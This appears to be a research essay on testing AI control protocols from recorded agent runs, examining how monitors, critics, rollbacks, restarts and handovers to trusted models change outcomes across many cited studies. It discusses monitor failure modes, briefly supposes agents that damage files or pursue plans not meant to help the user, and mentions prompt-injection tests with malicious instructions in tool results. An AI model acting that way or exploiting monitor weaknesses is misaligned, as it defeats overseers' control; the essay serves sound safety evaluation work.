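A substitute model that does well on recorded steps may do much worse on its own. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert, explains why. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert met. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the number of mistakes over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε, rather than the roughly *T*ε expected if the error rate stayed the same. After one mistake, the program may face situations the expert never met, such as a car halfway off the road, and its error rate there could be anything.

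In the worst case, a single mistake spoils every later step. If each step has a probability ε of introducing a mistake, the expected number of bad steps in a run of *T* steps is the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ for *t* from 1 to *T*. With a 1% error rate, that is about 0.5 over 10 steps and 11 over 50 steps, compared with 0.1 and 0.5 if mistakes stay isolated. Making the run five times as long therefore multiplies the expected number of bad steps by about twenty instead of five.

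The extra penalty grows much more slowly when the program can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that if one mistake adds at most *u* to the total penalty for a run of *T* steps, the extra penalty is at most *uT*ε. But ε here is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, so the tester has to let the program act to measure it. An error rate measured on recorded steps guarantees only the quadratic bound.

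Language models can also compound errors because earlier mistakes in their context make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start with a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake, so it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that probability is 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. They then had models look up numbers and keep a running total, with nothing else to do, and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Models with more errors in their history were less accurate at step 100, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

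Most current agents reason before acting, so this effect may be small for them. Where it does occur, it makes recordings misleading in a predictable direction. If a trusted model corrects an error at step five, the agent may do better at every later step than it did in the recording, where the error stayed in its context.

Differences do not always grow. *ControlScope* (2026) describes tests in which a reviewer looked at an agent's work once, at a fixed early point, and could revise it or leave it alone. One version of the reviewer could change only the arguments of an action, and the other could replace the planned workflow. In 214 of 216 paired trials, the final outcome matched that of the run with no revision. Much of this is because only 41 of the reviewer's 432 decisions led to a revision, but most of those revisions also left the outcome unchanged. A coding agent, for example, can pass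 the same tests with different versions of a function. Replay's assumption that other work is unaffected may therefore be roughly right for some tasks, but the tester cannot tell which ones from the recordings.

### Comparing an action with the recorded one

A tester can give a trusted model the recorded prefix, ask for its next action, and compare that with what the agent did. This takes little compute, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the trusted model's action is better. If the recorded action was a harmful deletion, a different command may be safe or may delete the same branches. If the recorded action was fine, a different one may be just as good.

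Websites that recommend news face a simpler version of this problem. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses logs of past visits to test new ways of choosing the article on Yahoo's front page. The log shows whether a visitor clicked on the displayed article, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. The method therefore discards every visit where the new algorithm would have chosen a different article and averages the clicks over the rest. The paper calls this method "replay", but it is more demanding than replay as defined here, because its results are unbiased only if the site chose the logged articles at random. With *K* articles and equal probabilities, it keeps one visit in *K*.

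The method also relies on each visit being independent of the one before. Each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so a protocol's choices would have to match the recording at every step after the flag. With ten equally likely actions per step, five matches in a row happen once in 100,000 runs. Real agents write free text, so they have far more than ten options.

Scoring each step by whether it matches the recording avoids the shortage of data, but it measures agreement with the recording rather than whether the action is right. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, considers a situation with three possible actions: the recorded one, an equally valid alternative, and a wrong one. Suppose one agent chooses the recorded action half the time and the valid alternative otherwise, while a second chooses the recorded action half the time and the wrong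 one otherwise. Both score 50%, even though the first is always right and the second is right only half the time.

Listing several valid actions for each step makes the comparison fairer. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on computer-using agents, did this by hand for its offline benchmark and found that agents' scores on single steps correlated strongly with their success in live tasks. Such a benchmark is a reasonable way to rank agents, but it helps less with a protocol because the lists cover only the situations in the recordings. If a trusted model asks the user about the forty branches and the user names three, there is no list of valid actions for the next step.

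## Does a more accurate monitor make a better intervention?

A monitor can be accurate on recorded runs and still make results worse when the system acts on its flags. Developers often choose a monitor by its accuracy on recordings because they expect better detection to lead to better results. A tester can check this by measuring a monitor on recordings, then letting it intervene in live runs and comparing the outcomes. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) did this with a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail its task. The monitor scored very well on recordings, but its interventions cut one agent's success rate by more than a third.

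### A good score on recordings and a drop in success

The monitor, which the paper calls a critic, is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose tasks require tools and web browsing. Each step was labeled by whether its whole run succeeded or failed, so the critic learned to estimate from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail.

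They then tested it on 1,372 samples from 21 tasks that were not in the training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.94, so a random sample from a failing run gets a higher failure score than one from a successful run 94% of the time. Chance would give 0.5. This is a strong result, although 21 tasks is not many and samples from the same task resemble each other.

The critic could trigger two responses. In rollback, which is close to resampling, the system restores the environment to its state before the agent's latest action and lets the agent try again. In the other, the action stands and the agent reads a warning that the critic predicts failure. The critic intervened when it put the probability of failure above 60%, up to three times per task. The researchers tried each response with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, adjusted to match the observed frequency of failure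 more closely. They compared these four variants with the same agents working alone.

| Success rate | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
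| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA, the same critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25.5 points and GLM-4.7's by between zero and four. On GAIA, every variant lowered every agent's success rate. That benchmark had only 30 tasks, so changes of less than about 12 points could be due to chance, but MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell by at least 30 points.

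ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, which these agents nearly always fail. The warning raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 2.8 points (p = 0.014), and rollback raised it by up to 2.1. The evidence for a gain is weak because the 2.8 points come from the best of four variants, and if the p-value is uncorrected, allowing for four tests would raise it to about 0.056. Still, intervening seemed to help only on ALFWorld, even though the critic had no training on it and was probably less accurate there than on the other two benchmarks.

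### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, and it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Suppose a tester runs *N* tasks once without the critic and once with it. Without it, the agent fails *F* tasks and completes *S*. With it, *C* of the failures become successes (recoveries) and *B* of the successes become failures (disruptions). The success rate therefore changes by (*C* − *B*)/*N*. Writing *p* = *F*/*N* for the failure rate without the critic, *r* = *C*/*F* for the recovery rate and *d* = *B*/*S* for the disruption rate gives

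change in success = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*.

This is positive when *p* · *r* > (1 − *p*) · *d*, which rearranges to

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In one pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 on its own. The critic's interventions recovered 7 of these and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so *r* was 17%, *d* was 19% and the threshold was 53%. The 42% failure rate was below the threshold, and the agent's success rate fell by four percentage points.

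Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a small pilot before switching a critic on. Their own pilot, with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, gave a failure rate of 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, and the expected change was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.107 − 0.062 = +0.045,

or 4.5 points. Even though the critic spoiled more than half of the successful runs, it helped on balance because there were so few of them to spoil.

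The pilot correctly predicted a gain on the full set of 202 tasks but overestimated it. The agent failed 94.2% of those tasks, so at the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, success should have risen by about 8 points. Rollback added at most 2.1 points. This is not very surprising, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks per pass, too few to estimate the disruption rate well.

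A tester can measure *p* from recordings of the agent working alone. The other two rates depend on what happens after the response, so they require live runs. Luck also affects them, because an agent that attempts the same task twice without intervention may succeed only once. By the paper's estimate, picking the better of two unaided attempts would raise success on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 points. Some recoveries and disruptions would therefore probably have occurred anyway, although on average such luck doesn't affect the net change.

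### How much the monitor's accuracy matters

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being corrected matters more than the critic's accuracy. Some of their tests support this. Qwen-3-8B completed 57% of HotPotQA tasks with no intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random steps. Replacing the stock warning with one written for the situation raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

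Their estimate for a perfect critic, however, suggests that better accuracy can help. If calibrated rollback applied only to runs that would otherwise fail, MiniMax-M2.1 would complete 68.0% of HotPotQA tasks instead of 38.5%. That is 4.0 points more than it completes without intervention. The 29.5-point difference comes from interrupting runs that would have succeeded, which a more accurate critic would have left alone.

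The critic could interrupt many good runs despite its AUROC of 0.94 because AUROC measures how well it ranks samples across all possible thresholds. That doesn't show how many false alarms occur at the threshold in use. AUROC also treats each sample separately, although false alarms add up over a run. In the pass through 100 tasks described above, 78 tasks received at least three interventions. The agent had failed only 42 tasks on its own, so those 78 included at least 36 of the 58 it could solve.

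All the disruptions on HotPotQA were in runs where the agent, left alone, would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one example, Qwen-3-8B was asked for the Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Without the critic, it immediately answered "Gweilo". With the critic, it went through three interventions and ended with Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which counted as wrong. Allowing interventions only after step five gave a success rate of 53%, close to the 54% that the critic reached at its best threshold.

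Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out how accuracy and response combine when the response is a clean restart, in which the agent begins the task again from its original state. Let *s* be the probability that the new attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. A failing run recovers if the monitor flags it and the restart works, so the recovery rate is the true positive rate (TPR) times *s*. The disruption rate is the false positive rate (FPR) times 1 − *s*. Hence

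change in success = *p* · TPR · *s* − (1 − *p*) · FPR · (1 − *s*).

If half of all runs fail, a monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes is right about 90% of runs. Restarting every flagged run changes the success rate by 0.5*s* − 0.05, where *s* is the probability that a restarted run succeeds. With this same monitor, a restart that never works lowers the success rate by five percentage points, one that works 10% of the time leaves it unchanged, and one that works 80% of the time raises it by 35 points.

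In this formula, raising the true positive rate or lowering the false positive rate never reduces success. A more accurate monitor therefore makes a better intervention, as long as the response stays the same and works equally well whether or not the monitor flags the run. But the improvement may be small. When restarts work 10% of the time, even a perfect monitor raises success by only five percentage points.

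Recordings can supply the missing outcome in the rare case of a clean restart, because a new attempt from the original state is like any other first attempt at the task. Jain and Vedam tested a rule that restarts the agent after 16 of its 30 model calls if it hasn't finished. They estimated from recorded attempts at seven coding tasks that the rule would raise the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.3 points and lower that of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 42.3, because DeepSeek often finishes after call 16. The small gain came from a single failed attempt. This method doesn't work if the new attempt inherits anything from the old one.

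In Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, both kinds of restart follow the same alarms. A monitor watched a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, with a threshold set to flag about a quarter of the successful runs. After an alarm, the agent either started from scratch or started afresh with the option of using the code changes from the interrupted attempt. The reported rates correspond to roughly these counts in 500 runs:

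| | Clean restart | Restart with earlier edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs that would have failed | 114 | 114 |
| …of which the restart recovered | 23 | 33 |
| Flagged runs that would have succeeded | 80 | 80 |
| …of which the restart spoiled | 22 | 7 |
| Change in success rate | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |

Most of the difference comes from the false alarms. An agent that can continue from its earlier edits usually still completes the task after an interruption, so a false alarm does less harm. The better response also increased the number of tokens processed by 44%, compared with 18% for the other response.

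The content of a warning can matter more than its timing. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of 348 studies, describes an experiment on agents whose tools sometimes fail. Moving a monitor's warnings to other points in the run, without changing their number, made no detectable difference (the monitor's own timing was 0.9 points better, 95% interval −4.4 to 6.1). But when the system always warned, adding information on how to recover raised the number of completed workflows from 30 to 43 out of 114.

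False alarms matter most when failures are rare. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms. For one robot, which failed 14% of its attempts, stopping and resetting after an alarm would reduce total cost only if the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1.0% of successful attempts. It flagged 7.25%. Across several monitors and test sets, standard measures of detection and timing favored the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms did not clearly reduce cost relative to never intervening in any of 15 cost comparisons. The limit on false alarms is strict partly because the researchers set the cost of a reset at ten times that of a typical successful attempt, but acting on this robot's alarms still increased total cost when they set it at only twice. With the same alarms, replacing the reset with a scripted recovery movement reduced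 the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13.

### Failure risk and intervention advantage

The restart formula assumes that a new attempt is equally likely to succeed after any alarm. But an agent that fails a task once may well fail it again, so it matters which failures the monitor catches. Suppose that 100 runs will fail and another model could rescue 50 of them. One monitor flags 90 of the 100, including 40 that can be rescued. A second monitor flags only the 50 that can be rescued. If both raise the same false alarms, the first has a much higher true positive rate, but the second leads to ten more recoveries.

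Zhang and colleagues define failure risk as the probability that continuing is no better than quitting. But the decision to intervene depends on the intervention advantage, which is the expected gain from intervening rather than continuing.

In their main experiments, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 deducted for a handover and 0.01 for each step. Take the earlier example of two runs with the same failure score, only one of which a stronger model could rescue, and suppose both have a failure risk of 82%. Ignoring the step deductions, continuing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 on average in each. A handover is worth 0.95 in the run that can be rescued and −1.05 in the other, where quitting is best. Any rule based only on the risk score chooses the same action in both runs, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

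Recalibrating the score doesn't help. If runs with a score of 0.82 actually fail 70% of the time, a calibrated monitor gives both runs 0.70, so their scores are still equal. Any strictly increasing adjustment keeps all runs in the same order, so thresholds can select exactly the same groups of runs as before. When the researchers recalibrated an agent's own confidence scores, the average calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but after they chose new thresholds, the quality of the decisions was exactly the same.

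To measure how often this problem arises, they branched recorded ALFWorld runs and, at each chosen point, tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. They scored each decision rule by its regret, the average amount by which its chosen option falls short of the best one. Among points where the learned failure score exceeded 0.7, handing over was best at 46% and quitting was best at 48%, and the two kinds of point were mixed together along the whole range. A high score was therefore good evidence that the agent should not continue, but it was almost no help in choosing between handing over and quitting.

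They then trained two monitors on the same 26 features of the run so far, using the same type of model and the same procedure for setting thresholds. One learned to predict whether the agent would fail if it continued, and the other learned to predict the utility of handing over. Changing this training label alone reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.34 to 0.50. Regret also fell from 0.295 to 0.098 in a second set of branches that started mostly from the middle of runs.

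These monitors could call on an unusually good expert. ALFWorld's built-in planner solves a task whenever a solution exists and fits in the remaining steps, so a low predicted value for handing over also indicates that the run can't be saved. When the researchers limited the expert to two or three steps, the monitor trained on the value of handing over did worse on average than the one trained on failure. Only a monitor that predicted the values of both continuing and handing over still had a clear advantage.

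The failure score also had an AUROC of only 0.74, well below that of the critic in Vasudev and colleagues. A better failure score would presumably have led to better decisions, but even a perfect one would be the same for two runs with equal risk of failure when only one of them could be rescued.

A live test followed, with GPT-5.4 taking over from two small agents on 300 new tasks. The test compared a controller trained on the outcomes of the branches with one that acted on the failure score.

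| | Handovers | Success | Failure | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Act on failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Act on predicted outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |

The controller trained on outcomes completed more tasks with fewer handovers. It also did better than handing over every time, presumably because the small agents complete some tasks that GPT-5.4 doesn't. Its advantage in utility is less impressive. It averaged 0.020 per task, compared with −0.146 for the failure score, but quitting every task after one step would have given −0.010. Because a failure lowers utility as much as a success raises it, much of the benefit may come from giving up at the right time, and the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of better handovers.

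The training labels for such a controller have to come from live branches. Collecting both the continuation and the handover took about twice as long as collecting the continuation alone. In a related experiment with four options, a quarter of the additional branches gave 92% of the benefit.

Predicting the value of intervening helped much less on other benchmarks. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On HotPotQA, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be due to chance. The intervention on GSM8K and HotPotQA was weak, since the same model just answered again with a tool.

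A controller can also decide from failure risk alone when its intervention is very reliable, because runs that need help then no longer differ in whether help would work. On GSM8K, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −0.5, so continuing with failure risk *p* has an expected score of (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* = 1 − 1.5*p*. If the intervention always produced the right answer and intervening subtracted 0.1 from the score, every run with an intervention would score 0.9, so intervening would be best whenever 1 − 1.5*p* < 0.9, or *p* > 1/15.

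### From task success to safety

Neither study shows that accurate monitors generally do harm, and Zhang and Chang, who examine both, warn against that conclusion. Interventions do help in other settings. *AgentTether*, which adds corrections to tool results, fixed 13 banking tasks that its version without live intervention failed, but failed 3 that the other version fixed. On airline tasks it made no net difference. In *CURA* (2026), a monitor for computer-use agents called in a much stronger model on 38 runs, recovering 23 of the agent's 70 failures.

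The agents in the two main studies were also small or are now dated, and it is hard to predict how stronger agents would change the results. A stronger agent fails less often, so an intervention has fewer failing runs to rescue and more successful runs to spoil. A stronger agent may also handle an interruption better, or have less to learn from it. When Wang and colleagues tested written feedback from another model, the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter agent rose by 4.2 points and that of a 27-billion-parameter agent fell by 3.2.

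A bigger problem with applying these results to safety is that both studies count completed tasks, not harm. The recovery–disruption formula works equally well for harm if *p* is the share of runs that end in harm without a response, *r* the share of those that the response makes safe, and *d* the share of harmless runs that it makes harmful. But these rates may be very different from the rates for task failure. With the critic active, the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%. These count as failed tasks, even though leaving a trivia question unanswered harms nobody.

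For safety, *d* is probably close to zero if the system stops the run, except where stopping halfway is dangerous. Warnings, resampling and handovers let the work continue, so there are more opportunities for new harm. Because serious harm is rare, even a small *d* can cancel the benefit. If 1% of runs end in harm and the response prevents 80% of these cases, harm falls by 0.8 percentage points. New harm in only about 0.8% of the harmless runs would undo that.

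The few live tests of safety again show that catching violations is not enough. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), customer-service agents handled airline and retail requests under rules such as verifying the customer's identity first. A verifier could block an action and send it back for revision. It intercepted up to 94% of violations (the paper describes these as actions in one place and as episodes in another), but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The agents were small models that also acted as their own verifiers. After three rejected proposals, the system carried out the last one anyway, so the design of the response caused some of the violations.

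*ToolSafe* (2026) reports better results with feedback. Its guardrail explains what is wrong with a proposed tool call to the agent, which then continues its task. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, this reduced successful attacks without lowering the completion rate for legitimate tasks, and sometimes raised it. Agents completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks under a competing system that ended the run when it detected an attack.

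## How far does a run diverge when another model takes over?

To score defer-to-trusted without running it, a tester needs a substitute for the part of the run after the handover. One option is the rest of the first model's recorded run, which is a fair substitute if the new model would have continued in much the same way. Another is the new model's own recording of the same task, which works if a model does about as well after taking over as it does from the start. Gonuguntla compared both substitutes with live handovers in about 900 runs of coding agents.

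### Branches with and without a change of model

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, with tests that show whether the agent fixed the problem. The agent worked through a command line and had at most 50 steps. Gonuguntla used two models from the same family, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters.

For each task, one of the models worked until its run ended. The test program then branched the run 30% and 70% of the way through by repeating the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment. At each point, it gave the recorded history once to the other model and once to the same model, as a control, and let each continue live. The same model may act differently the second time, so only divergence beyond the control's can be attributed to the change of model.

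Gonuguntla also checked whether the rebuilt environments matched the originals by comparing return codes, the numbers that show whether each command succeeded. Among 11,702 repeated commands in 708 branches, one return code differed from the recording. A command can return the same code and still print different text, but an error in rebuilding would affect the controls as much as the handovers, so it can't explain a difference between them.

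Gonuguntla ran the experiment on 30 tasks of all difficulties, on 30 easy tasks, and on 30 easy tasks with a reminder about the step limit, with handovers in both directions each time. This gave 359 control branches and 358 handovers.

### The rest of the first model's run

Suppose a recording continues with five commands: list the files, open one, edit it, run the tests, submit. The new model lists the files, searches for a function, makes the same edit and submits. Turning the recorded list into the new one takes one replacement and one deletion. The edit distance is this number of changes divided by the length of the longer list, so here it is 2/5, or 0.4. It ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

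Replay validity is the share of the recorded commands that come before the first difference. In the example it is 1/5, or 20%. The later edit doesn't count, even though it matches the recorded one, because by then the new model has read something that the recording doesn't contain.

| Recorded model | Continued by | Branch point | Edit distance | Branches that diverged | Replay validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
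| 4B | 4B (control) | 30% | 0.67 | 95.5% | 27.3% |
| 4B | 14B | 30% | 0.94 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 4B | 4B (control) | 70% | 0.49 | 90.1% | 62.7% |
| 4B | 14B | 70% | 0.75 | 98.9% | 34.4% |
| 14B | 14B (control) | 30% | 0.23 | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| 14B | 4B | 30% | 0.90 | 97.8% | 8.0% |
| 14B | 14B (control) | 70% | 0.16 | 50.0% | 85.8% |
| 14B | 4B | 70% | 0.61 | 83.3% | 39.4% |

After an early handover, only 3.2% or 8.0% of the recorded steps were still valid, depending on the direction. A tester who scored the rest of the recording would be judging the new model almost entirely in situations it never reached. The runs usually diverged at the first command, which differed in 73.9% of early handovers to the larger model and 76.7% of those to the smaller one, compared with 35.2% and 5.6% of the matching controls.

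More of the recording remained valid after late handovers, at 34.4% and 39.4% of steps. This is partly because a branch at 70% has less than half as many steps left as one at 30%, so each matching command makes up a larger share of them. But the new models also matched the recording for longer. Among the branches where the larger model took over and diverged, the average number of matching commands rose from 0.6 to 3.6. Models may have fewer ways to differ late in a run, since the remaining work is often to run the tests and submit.

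The 4-billion-parameter model's controls are a problem because more than 90% of them diverged from the model's own recording. Gonuguntla ran both models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word and should in theory repeat itself exactly. The larger model did so in half of its control branches. Gonuguntla attributes the smaller model's divergence to the compressed number format in which the server ran it. That is plausible, but the two setups differed in the model as well as the format.

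Runs of other coding agents also diverge. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs, ten on each of 500 tasks under each of twelve setups. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their text. Temperature 0 delayed the split considerably but did not prevent it, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change a close choice between two words. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source. The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

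The cleanest measurement therefore comes from the early handover from the larger model to the smaller one, where the controls were steadiest. This handover raised the edit distance by 0.66 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.74). A handover in the other direction raised the distance by only 0.27, but the control was already at 0.67 and the maximum is 1.

Both measures compare commands letter by letter, so two ways of listing the same folder count as different. They show that the new run's steps differ from the recorded ones. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the new run ends differently.

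### The second model's own recording

Gonuguntla also built a stitching evaluator, a program that predicts the result of a handover by looking up how the second model did when it worked on the task alone. If the 14-billion-parameter model failed a task in its own recorded run, the evaluator predicts that the model will also fail after taking over. Benchmarks for choosing between models on single questions use the same method, which is sound there because every model gets the same question.

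The evaluator agreed with the live result in 96.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the direction and timing of the handover. This sounds excellent, but the models working alone solved between 0% and 3% of their tasks, so nearly every prediction was "failure" and nearly every result was a failure. Across all 356 handovers that Gonuguntla could score, the counts were:

| | Live success | Live failure |
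|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted failure | 3 | 351 |

The evaluator missed all three successes and predicted two that did not happen. Its overall agreement was 351/356 (98.6%), but a program that always answered "failure" would have agreed in 353 cases (99.2%).

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes, and put their accuracy at 95.6% to 98.6%, according to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. In the usual tabulation, 28 of the 100 were right and another 23 tornadoes came without a forecast, so he was right 96.6% of the time. If he had never forecast a tornado, he would have been right 98.2% of the time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, still puts his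 forecasts at a 36% improvement over random chance. They were useful because he caught more than half of the tornadoes with few warnings, whereas the stitching evaluator caught none of its three successes.

Serious harm is also rare, so the same mistake is easy to make in safety tests. If 10 of 1,000 live runs under a protocol end in harm, a method that always predicts no harm is right 99% of the time. A tester should report how many harmful runs the method predicted correctly, how many it missed, and how many harmless runs it predicted would end in harm.

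Agreement can mislead about the agent's work as well as its success. Many of Gonuguntla's runs ended without a patch, the set of code changes that an agent submits as its answer, and two empty patches count as a perfect match. In early branches from the smaller model's recordings, no patches matched when both runs had submitted one. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the evaluator's predicted patches scored between 0.00 and 0.11 against the real ones. But even a model's own recorded patch scored only 0.31 or 0.53 against the one it wrote in a control branch, so no method based on recordings could have come close to 1.

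Five decisive predictions are very few, and they seem to come from only three tasks, because a task could be counted at both branch points. The evidence that handovers changed outcomes is equally weak. Five handovers, again on three tasks, turned a failure into a success or the reverse, and no control did. If such changes were equally likely with and without a new model, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing them only after handovers in all three tasks.

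A protocol's value also depends on the average outcome, in which individual errors can cancel out. The evaluator predicted 2 successes in 356 handovers and there were 3, so its estimate of the success rate was close, but with such small numbers this was luck. Testing whether stitching gets the average right requires models that solve a good share of their tasks.

### Handovers between stronger models

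*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) ran handovers on the same 500 tasks with much more capable models. It paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol from OpenAI. One model worked live for a set number of steps, then the other received the full history and finished the task. The paper studied cost and quality and did not test the stitching rule, but it reports how each model did alone on the same tasks, which is what the rule would predict.

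| Handover | First model alone | Second model alone (stitching prediction) | Live handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% |
| Opus to Haiku | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| Sol to Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% |

Stitching would have overestimated success by 10 and 16 points when the stronger model took over, and underestimated it by 11 and 17 points when the weaker model did. Each configuration had only one run per task, but the figures are averages over seven handover points. The errors are also well above the 2 to 6 point gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' data.

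The first model's success rate is closer to the live result than the second model's in all four rows, but it is still off by 5 to 10 points. The midpoint between the two models' rates would have been a good estimate for the Anthropic pair but a poor one for the OpenAI pair. When Sol took over from Luna, the success rate rose by only about a third of the gap between them, and when Luna took over from Sol, it kept about four fifths of Sol's advantage.

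In Gonuguntla's experiment, the rest of the first model's recording was a more valid substitute when the handover came late. The stitching rule, by contrast, was less accurate for later handovers. Its error grew from 7 points for the earliest handovers to 12 for the later ones when Haiku handed over to Opus, and from 11 to 20 when Luna handed over to Sol. This makes sense because a handover before the first step produces the second model's own run, and one after the last step leaves the first model's run unchanged. In between, the new model works with files and a history that neither recording contains.

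The error can be much larger when the models are further apart. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) rebuilt the environment from recorded actions, as Gonuguntla did, and let a small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, take over from Kimi K3 after 30% of its run. The small model solved 29.2% of 113 long coding tasks alone and 69.9% after taking over, so a tester who relied on its own recordings would have been off by about 41 points. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5%.

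### What carries over to defer-to-trusted

The trusted model in defer-to-trusted is often the weaker one. In these experiments, a weaker model did better after taking over than we would expect from its own recordings, so those recordings would probably understate the protocol's usefulness. But the first models in these experiments had been trying to solve the task. After a flag, the trusted model may inherit files that an agent damaged, or a plan that was never meant to help the user, and its own clean run could then overstate how well it would do.

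The outcome also depends on what the trusted model sees. When Ganz and colleagues passed on the edited files but none of the history, success rose to 72.4% for Haiku to Opus and 79.7% for Luna to Sol. When the weaker model took over, the same change lowered success to 60.9% and 75.4%. In the *AgentBaton* test, the small model's score dropped from 69.9% to 56.6% when it could look up the history in a file instead of having it in its prompt. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compared nine pairs of models in 6,120 takeovers, and in every pair the successor typically needed more steps if it got only the files. A developer who is wary of the first agent's text may want to withhold it, but recordings of either model working alone can't show the effect of doing so.

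Gonuguntla's finding that the next steps change almost immediately probably applies to defer-to-trusted too. If anything, I expect more divergence under that protocol. The branches in these experiments began at fixed points in ordinary work, while the protocol hands over just when the agent has proposed something the trusted model is supposed to avoid.

The size of the effect on outcomes does not carry over to intervention protocols. All of these handovers lasted until the end of the run, so they don't show what happens if the first agent gets control back after one step. The experiments also measured task completion, not harm.

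### Removing one search result

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested a much smaller change than replacing the model. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered HotPotQA questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times and reading up to ten paragraphs per search. For each paragraph the agent had read, they deleted that paragraph from the search results, kept everything before it as recorded, and ran the agent live from there. This gave 23,322 deletions to analyze across 1,000 questions.

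They scored each deletion on whether the final answer got worse, whether the agent's next search found fewer of the relevant paragraphs, and whether the agent needed more searches. They rescaled each measure to a 0–1 range and added the three together. A deletion that changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a higher score means the agent was worse off without the deleted paragraph.

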